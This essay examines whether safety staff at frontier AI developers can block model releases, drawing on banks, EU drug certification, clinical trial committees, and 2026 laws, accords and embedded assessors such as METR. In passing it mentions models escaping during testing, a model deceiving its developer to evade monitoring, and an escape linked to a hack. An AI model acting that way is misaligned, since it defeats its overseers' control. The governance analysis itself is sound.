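Better access to information would help more than harsher punishment. Reviewers could read test results and logs directly instead of waiting for the product team's summary. If they had a 40% chance of finding the flaw themselves, the punishment would need to exceed only 0.25D. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who may notice when something is missing. Staff can report a breach of the policy to either the responsible scaling officer or an executive outside that officer's reporting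 line.

A simpler answer to Deming's objection is to keep the product team responsible for showing that its model is safe and have the safety department only judge the result. If the department returns incomplete work, the team has a reason to be careful.

Anthropic has tried to spread responsibility in another way. Nolan reports that it moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. These people bring knowledge that a separate safety department might lack. However, the transfers don't give anyone the power to stop a launch, and management can reverse them.

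### Tests too weak to carry a veto

AI developers admit that their tests are unreliable. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. When it revised its safety policy in 2024, it warned that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be too strict. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. If so, safety staff with a veto may block many harmless models, and the company might learn more from a limited release than from another month of testing.

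Weak tests can still be worth acting on when the possible harm is large. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one has a 0.5% chance. Let H now be the harm from releasing a dangerous model. If D = 10 and H = 1,000, as before, the company should block flagged models and release the others.

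| Rule | Average cost per model |
|---|---|
| Release everything | 20 |
| Block everything | 10 |
| Block only flagged models | 6.1 |

Safety staff would also struggle to keep their colleagues' support, because on the same figures about 12 of every 13 models they blocked would have been safe. Product managers would remember those models, and safety staff could seldom prove that the remaining one would have caused a disaster.

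Even so, staged release is more a reason to apply a veto at each stage than to abolish it. It also does nothing to stop models from escaping during testing.

Safety staff can more easily justify asking for time than declaring a model dangerous. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios. A hold that ends when a named test is complete doesn't require staff to judge the model beforehand.

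Anthropic is trying a delay that doesn't depend on test results. Lotz reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. Nobody has to prove anything to start such a delay, so flaws in the tests can't undermine it. But unreliable tests become a problem again on day 15 if safety staff want an extension and their only evidence is a worrying but ambiguous result.

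### Captured or decorative

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulators tend to end up serving the industries they regulate. A safety officer inside a company is even closer to the people under review and may own part of the business. An officer with $20 million in shares who expects a delay to cut the share price by 5% would lose $1 million by ordering one. The officer could also misuse the veto by withholding approval until management agreed to an unrelated demand, such as a larger department.

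Independence rules can reduce these temptations. Anthropic already bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports, and everyone above them in their organisation, from holding a financial interest in the company. It could apply the same principle to an internal officer by paying that person in cash rather than equity. Requiring the officer to explain each refusal in writing would make it harder to use the veto as a bargaining chip.

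A veto can be too weak to matter and still make the company look safe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related complaint about "Pacing the Frontier", that its references to security measures and oversight made the danger from self-improving AI seem manageable by ordinary means. Lawmakers who hear that a company's safety team can stop any model may likewise see less need for a law.

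GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. By that reasoning, a company whose chief executive would ignore a veto should describe its safety staff as advisers. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies, gives a reason to value imperfect commitments. A company that has announced it needs certain protections before training a model will probably work hard on them, because falling short in public would be embarrassing.

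A weak veto, which the chief executive can overrule, relies on embarrassment to discourage overruling. Overruling a safety officer embarrasses the chief executive only if people find out, so a weak veto needs disclosure much more than a strong one does.

### Which arguments rule out every veto

Only two of these arguments could rule out every veto, and both need extreme assumptions. The competition argument would rule them all out if rivals were certain to cause the same harm anyway. The concealment argument would do so if product teams hid so much from safety staff with a veto that those staff prevented less harm than well-informed advisers would. The other arguments mostly count against a final veto, which nobody inside the company can lift.

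| Argument | Against a veto that management can appeal | Against a final veto |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed incentives | Weak, if the appeal is quick and the judges bear both costs | Strong |
| Competition | Raises the threshold for blocking | The same, and nobody can lift a block if a rival's release changes the case |
| Accountability | Weak, since the board can hear the appeal | Strong, unless the certificate or a contract creates the veto |
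| Concealment | Moderate | Stronger, because teams have more to lose |
| Weak tests | Favours short holds over verdicts | Strong |
| Capture or decoration | Moderate | Strong for capture, weak for decoration |

Allowing appeals helps most with the problem of skewed incentives. In the earlier example, wrongly blocking a model with a 0.2% risk lost 8. If an appeal corrected the mistake after a short delay, reducing the loss to 1, the veto would be worth having unless low-risk models outnumbered models with a 5% risk by more than 40 to 1. Without an appeal, the limit was 5 to 1.

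Appeals don't help when management has captured the safety officer, because management has no reason to appeal an approval. Other safety staff would need the right to challenge it. The people who decide appeals also have to understand the evidence. A part-time board that hears only management's side will probably overturn justified blocks as well as unjustified ones.

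## Officers who can say no in banks, drug production and clinical trials

Other industries have already had to decide who may refuse, who hears the appeal and what evidence both of them see. In the European Union, a drug company can't sell a batch of medicine until a named person has certified it. A bank's chief risk officer has wider duties but often less control over any single deal. The committee that monitors a clinical trial can usually only recommend stopping it, but companies have abandoned very expensive drugs on such advice.

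### What risk officers change at banks

A chief risk officer is the executive who tracks everything a bank could lose money on, from bad loans to trading positions. Many banks divide this work using the "three lines" model. The traders and lenders who take a risk are responsible for managing it. A separate risk department, under the chief risk officer, sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check whether the whole system works and report to the board.

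Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with stronger risk departments had smaller losses. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored every bank on six measures, including whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that person was among its five best-paid executives, and how often the board's risk committee met. They then measured the average fall in each bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days.

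That average fall was 4.7%. If a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, its fall the next year was 5% to 13% smaller, which would make it roughly 4.1% to 4.4%. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

A cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky loans, so the officer may not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, and concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result. But they also found signs that a bank's culture is fixed. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker controls in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight,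 neither was clearly linked to risk within the same bank.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared the share returns of banks whose risk officers reported to different people. The comparison covered July 2007 to December 2008 and allowed for size, capital and other differences. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the remaining banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower.

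The 52-point gap is far larger than anyone should expect a reporting line to produce. Only 85 of the 372 banks in the full sample gave enough detail for this comparison. Of those, seven had an officer reporting to the board and six had one reporting to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse, the group's average would have dropped by 10. Aebi and colleagues also had no valid way to separate the effect of the reporting line from whatever led a bank to choose it.

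The same study found that having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, while each meeting the committee held during the year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those estimates, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to be associated with higher returns than having no committee. The average committee met about four times.

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add these with banks that already had them, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one comparison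 gave weak evidence that the officer increased it.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reports that banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed risk officers. The officers wanted the best return for a given risk, which made derivatives attractive. Appointing an officer may also have made other executives feel that they had done their duty and could take more chances. Pernell told the University of Toronto that banks had expected the appointments to reduce risky behaviour, but that they increased the kind that helped cause the 2008 crash.

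These results can be reconciled because Dodd-Frank forced banks to create a chief risk officer post, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well supported the person in it was. An AI developer that appoints a chief risk officer and changes nothing else should expect little benefit. None of the four studies measured whether the officer could block a deal, so they don't show what a veto would add.

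### Lehman raises its limits

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, had a firm-wide risk limit that sounded like a veto. It told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the limit was a "binding constraint" that the bank could not exceed under any circumstances.

In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, the property company Archstone, even though the deal would clearly break its risk limit. For several months it left $2.3 billion of that commitment out of its risk calculation, and then it raised the limit. Between December 2006 and December 2007 Lehman raised the limit three times, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, told Congress that Lehman would not have made the investment if it had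 kept to its own rules.

Lehman also ran stress tests, which estimate losses in a bad market, but left out commercial real estate and other risky holdings. The tests it shared with the SEC showed losses below $4 billion. In 2008, staff experimented with including the missing assets, and the estimated loss was $9.4 billion in one scenario and $13.4 billion in another.

During 2006 and 2007, the risk department at Lehman Brothers reported to the head of a business line. According to the training firm Financial Training Partners, Lehman replaced its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, in 2007 after she resisted a higher limit. Her successor was the chief financial officer, who had no experience in risk management.

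The SEC learned in October 2007 that Lehman was more than 20% over a limit the bank had recently raised. The SEC asked whether the right people inside the bank knew, and did nothing more. Valukas, appointed by the bankruptcy court to investigate, found no good grounds for suing executives over these decisions. The executives had expected the deals to make money, and the law did not require them to follow the bank's own limits.

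Lehman's risk models worked and its board heard about the breaches, but the risk limit failed because the people it constrained could also raise it. An AI developer's capability thresholds have the same weakness if management can rewrite them while a model is awaiting approval. Lehman's limit would have been much stronger if raising it had required the consent of someone outside management and the higher limit had applied only to later deals.

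### A signature for every batch

European drug law gives a "qualified person" the narrow power to refuse to certify a batch of medicine for sale. *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* explains that every company with a licence to manufacture medicines must name at least one such person, whose education and experience must meet legal standards. The company cannot sell a batch until this person certifies that its manufacture and testing complied with the law and with the drug's official authorisation.

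The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires manufacturers to keep each drug batch in quarantine until a qualified person certifies it, with physical or electronic safeguards to separate it from the goods for sale. The qualified person can therefore hold back a batch by not signing, even if a manager wants it released quickly.

Nobody can personally check every ingredient and machine. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* describes a short list of duties that the qualified person must fulfil personally and 21 others that colleagues may carry out. For those 21 duties, the qualified person can rely on the company's quality systems, but must have continuing assurance that the reliance is justified. This is a sensible answer to the worry that one officer can't understand everything, and it makes it harder for the officer to blame mistakes on a subordinate's summary.

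Qualified persons are answerable for their own signatures. EU law requires member states to enforce the role's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and allows authorities to suspend a qualified person as soon as proceedings begin. Qualified persons therefore risk their careers as well as their jobs if they give in to a manager, and they can cite that risk when they refuse.

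The qualified person's right to refuse a batch is strong partly because it covers a narrow question. NSF-DBA's *Draft Annex 16* (2013) notes that the qualified person answers for whether a particular batch followed the rules, while the company holding the drug's authorisation remains responsible for how the product performs over its lifetime. Regulators have already decided that the drug is worth selling. A frontier model has no approved recipe to match, and each one is closer to a new drug than to another batch of an old one.

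### Advice that ends a trial

For new drugs, the nearest equivalent is the data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who examine a trial's results while it is running. In many large trials, the patients, their doctors and the company paying for the trial (the sponsor) don't know who is receiving the drug, but the committee can see how patients in each group are doing. It recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor normally decides.

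In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients counted 82 deaths among those taking it with an older drug and 51 among those taking the older drug alone. If torcetrapib had made no difference, a gap that wide would have appeared in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and its chief executive had promoted it to investors only days earlier. The company stopped the trial immediately and abandoned the drug.

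Pfizer had formal authority, but the committee had much of the real authority because it could see the early results and Pfizer could not. Trial rules keep these results from the sponsor because seeing them could lead it to bias the rest of the trial. At an AI developer, management can see the same test results as the safety staff and usually knows more about the model.

Committees also agree with the sponsor beforehand on how bad the figures must be before they recommend stopping. This protects the sponsor from false alarms. A committee that checks the data five times, using the usual 5% standard each time, has about a 14% chance of seeing a difference that isn't real. Stricter limits for the early checks bring that chance back down. If the figures cross a limit and the sponsor wants to continue anyway, it would have to reject a rule it had already accepted.

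Ignoring the committee's advice would be risky for the company as well as embarrassing. Doctors could refuse to enrol more patients, ethics boards could withdraw their approval, and regulators would ask questions when the company applied to sell the drug. If more patients died, their families' lawyers could use the committee's warning against the company.

Outside attention can work quickly. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee objected that the company might have used outdated figures, and the US government institute that had helped set up the committee made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76% that week. The dispute was about reporting rather than stopping a trial, but it depended on the committee being able to tell someone besides the sponsor.

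### Seven features of a binding right

These cases, along with NASA's technical authority, suggest seven features to look for when a company says its safety staff can stop a model.

| Feature | An example elsewhere | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision | A qualified person certifies one batch | OpenAI's 2026 guidelines cover starting or continuing a training run |
| No release without a signature | Uncertified medicine stays in quarantine | OpenAI's board committee seems to work this way, but its Safety Advisory Group doesn't |
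| Independent budget and reporting line | Banks' internal auditors report to the board | OpenAI put its safety teams under a research leader in 2026 |
| Protection from dismissal | EU banks need the board's approval to remove the head of risk | OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group |
| Access to raw data | Monitoring committees see results hidden from the sponsor | Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees |
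| A written route of appeal | NASA's technical authority can take a dispute to the head of the agency | Published accounts of OpenAI's training guidelines mention none |
| Personal liability | Authorities can suspend a qualified person | OpenAI uses performance reviews for the leaders in charge of a run |

The first two matter most because together they require anyone who wants to launch to ask the officer first. Without them, even an officer with a large budget and excellent data can learn about a release from the news, as OpenAI's directors did with ChatGPT.

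A required signature is a much weaker safeguard if management can replace the person who withholds it. Suppose a model is unsafe and each possible head of safety would independently refuse to approve it with probability 0.9. If the chief executive can try five people in turn, the chance that at least one signs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Protecting the head of safety from dismissal reduces the number of attempts. A company could also require any replacement to read the earlier refusal and answer it in writing, which should make the second person harder to persuade than the first.

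Personal liability is the feature that needs the most care to copy. It gives officers a reason to resist pressure, but it can also make them refuse too often, since nobody suspends a qualified person for causing a delay. The drug industry limits this problem by tying liability to compliance with a written standard. Punishing an AI safety officer whenever an approved model later caused harm would encourage long delays. It would be fairer to punish the officer for approving a model after skipping a required test or hiding a bad result.

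### Risk officers and auditors for AI developers

Proposals for AI developers have borrowed more from banks than from drug factories. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and test for dangerous capabilities. Most also supported having chief risk officers, board risk committees and internal audit teams. But the survey described the risk officer as a senior executive responsible for risk management, without specifying what that person could block. Respondents therefore supported the kind of post that Dodd-Frank required, which by itself seems to have done little for banks.

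In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued for a team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. It would check whether the company's safety practices work and tell directors if management's account was wrong. These auditors would not approve launches, so they would not replace a veto, but they could greatly help someone who already has one. For example, they could tell OpenAI's part-time Safety and Security Committee which tests were missing from a report. They would need unusual technical skill to do this, and people with that skill can earn more building models.

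The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on independence. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. One accepted option is to give the monitoring to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan's double role at Anthropic would not have fitted that description. The code also calls for adequate staff, money and computing power, but it does not give the risk officer a veto.

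*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing much of the risk management work before the final training run begins, when changing course is cheaper. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines also apply at that stage, and the vetoes they give reviewers are closer to the qualified person's signature than anything in the other proposals.

A developer could combine the two traditions by asking its head of safety to certify a narrow set of facts before each release. The certificate might confirm that staff ran every required test on the exact version being released, that the results stayed within limits set before training, and that any unresolved objections are attached in the objectors' own words. Computer systems could block the release of any model without a certificate, much as a warehouse holds back uncertified stock. A training run has no finished model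 to test, so its certificate would have to cover security, monitoring and the conditions for pausing, and the head of safety would have to sign again at each agreed checkpoint.

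## Laws, contracts and outside assessors that enforce internal rights

A company that required its head of safety to certify each release could drop the rule a month later. Whether it keeps the rule when the rule gets in the way of a launch depends partly on whether anyone outside the company can enforce it.

| Instrument | What it requires about who decides | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
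| California's SB 53 | The company describes its own governance | State attorney general; staff can sue over retaliation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The company describes its own governance and follows it | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it divide responsibility for risk among directors, executives and auditors | European Commission, through the AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
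| White House Accord | An independent board committee oversees safety controls | Nobody | None |
| Agreements with embedded assessors | Nothing | The company and the assessor | Mainly bad publicity |
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release | State attorney general | Most likely a court order to comply |

Only the memorandum gives anyone inside a company something like a veto, and it covers one company. The others mostly require a developer to describe a process it chose and, in some cases, to follow that process.

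### Holding a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the framework must cover governance practices that ensure the company follows its own process. It must also cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight. A company can comply while leaving every decision to its chief executive.

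New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. She signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, on the New York State Senate's website, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. They must explain how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The act doesn't specify who should make either decision.

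The duty to comply could still help safety staff by giving legal force to a veto that the company created voluntarily. For example, a developer's framework might require the head of safety's signature before any model is released. If the chief executive released one without it, the company would have broken its own framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty.

But this also gives companies a reason to be vague, since they can't break a promise to require sign-off if they never made one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to satisfy SB 53, doesn't identify who approves a model.

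A company can also change its framework. Both laws give it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, and DLA Piper notes that California's law does not define "material modification". Read literally, the laws would let management remove the signature rule, release the model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. Having to justify the change might embarrass management, but the people bound by the limit could still raise it, as they did at Lehman Brothers.

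The fines are small, too. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a delayed launch costs $10 million a week, as in the earlier example about testing budgets, $1 million covers about 17 hours of delay and $3 million about two days. A company might still obey the law to avoid a public lawsuit in which it had to hand over internal documents.

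The California and New York legislatures had both passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, which Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's original RAISE Act contained a similar ban, which the amended text omits. With such a ban, a safety officer could have told the chief executive that a launch was illegal as well as unwise. But "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and nobody knows how courts would have applied it to a model whose dangers experts disputed.

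### What New York's regulator will see

The RAISE Act requires large developers to give a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services some information that the public won't get. They must normally send the office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

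The definition of an incident is narrow. Catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. If nobody is hurt and the losses are smaller, an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer's lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

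The office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It might be able to require developers to report each year how often management overruled their safety reviewers. Outsiders would learn more about the reviewers' real authority from that count than from the frameworks. The act doesn't mention such a count, and developers would probably resist it.

### Protection for the employee who objects

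SB 53 does more for safety staff as whistleblowers than as decision-makers. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53.

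An employee who suffers retaliation can go to court without waiting for the attorney general. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons. This shift in the burden of proof matters because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

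According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must share reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone accused in a report. This gives safety staff a legal route to the board, but a developer could easily release a model before the next quarterly update.

The amended RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection, so staff in New York would have to rely on the state's general labour law. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

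None of these protections lets an employee stop a launch. A researcher fired for reporting a dangerous model might win her job back a year after the model's release. The protections can still make a formal veto more useful, because a safety officer with less to fear is more likely to use it.

### Europe's code and the power behind it

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Unlike most release rules, this one also covers development, but the company sets the criteria and makes the judgement.

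The code divides responsibility for risk and calls for adequate resources in more specific terms than either American law. A safety team with the budget to run only four of ten tests could cite the provision on resources, and a regulator could ask the company to explain the shortfall.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The AI Act itself applies to every company that offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $900 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

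The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is stronger than any the companies' own safety staff have, but the Commission may learn of a problem only after release. A recall does little about published weights, or about a model the developer uses only on its own servers in California.

### The White House Accord

The heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it calls for:

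- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above.

The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the same date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing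 their work.

The arrangement could keep directors better informed, since the auditor's findings should reach them without passing through management. It doesn't give the committee the power to halt a model. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems, but a chief executive could agree to fix one after launch.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Signatories still have reason to take it seriously, because the White House had already delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 until it was satisfied with the safety checks. Such pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, and safety staff can't invoke it themselves.

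Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in stricter standards, asked in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair because financial auditors need a licence and can lose it, whereas an AI company can choose its assessor from a young field with no comparable regulator.

### Assessors who work inside the companies

Anthropic had begun bringing in outsiders before the accord's deadlines. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members received equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive information but cannot veto a report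 (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire similarly let each group work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay matters most just before a launch, when a report that arrives a month late can't affect the decision to release.

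None of these agreements lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change its practices. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

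Assessors can still shift decisions by informing someone who does have power. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, a part-time committee had a 0.2 chance of learning the facts about an AI model. If an assessor's report independently gives the committee a 0.5 chance, its overall chance rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, which in that example was enough to halve management's share of the decisions. The report has no such effect if it goes only to management or reaches the committee after the launch.

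### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research shows how much such access can reveal. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR was able to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

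METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The figure was 1.97, so "less than two" was accurate, but most readers would have imagined a lower number. The difference also matters for internal decisions, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A safety officer who believes the company is close to that threshold has a much stronger case for caution than one who believes it is far away.

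In November METR used internal data to publish a separate estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

The public could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, because a description of how one company doubled its pace would interest its rivals. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR on one of the subjects where they most need evidence.

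METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redactions were less of a problem in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the four companies. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, METR found no redactions that were important to its conclusions.

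METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's wording, which is some evidence against Gyges's view that METR is too close to the company to be useful. Its reviews can also change what the company publishes. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote in May that it expected the public version to change along the lines discussed in its updated review. But METR has no power to order the company to halt a training run.

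### Who would go to court?

A contract can be stronger than these laws because a court may order a company to honor it, while the fines in New York and California come only after a violation. If OpenAI's management tried to release a model after the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had refused approval, the OpenAI Foundation could ask a judge to block the release, arguing that money could not undo the harm.

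However, somebody has to bring the case. The SSC's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company it controls. To enforce it in court, the Foundation's directors would have to vote to sue a company whose board most of them also sit on. OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar problem with their joint safety board. The two companies were close business partners when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's review, and there is no public sign that OpenAI took legal action.

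A different weakness of Anthropic's trust is that the public apparently can't enforce it, though the company and large groups of stockholders can. A head of safety with a protective employment contract could sue over a dismissal, but courts are generally more willing to award money than to order reinstatement.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed because they don't depend on OpenAI for money or jobs. Their agreements require regular meetings with the leaders of the nonprofit and the company, and one provision lets an attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Those experts can help assess technical evidence, which few state lawyers could do alone. An attorney general might still hesitate to take on a large local employer, or might not learn of a dispute until it was over.

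Outsiders have trouble even telling whether there are grounds to sue. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's record on 20 commitments in the agreements. It rated the company compliant on five, presumed compliant on eight and potentially in breach on three. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

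The state laws leave a similar gap. According to Not For Private Gain, some people have claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. They can publish their arguments and complain to the attorney general, but only that office can seek civil penalties under California's SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's act explicitly creates no private right to sue.

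Investors may be the most eager to sue. Anthropic now sells shares to the public, so if it told investors that it would release no model without a certain approval and then did so, shareholders who lost money could accuse it of misleading them. They would have to show that the statement was false and important. Because they would be suing over the share price rather than the danger, they would have no reason to sue if the launch went well and the shares rose.
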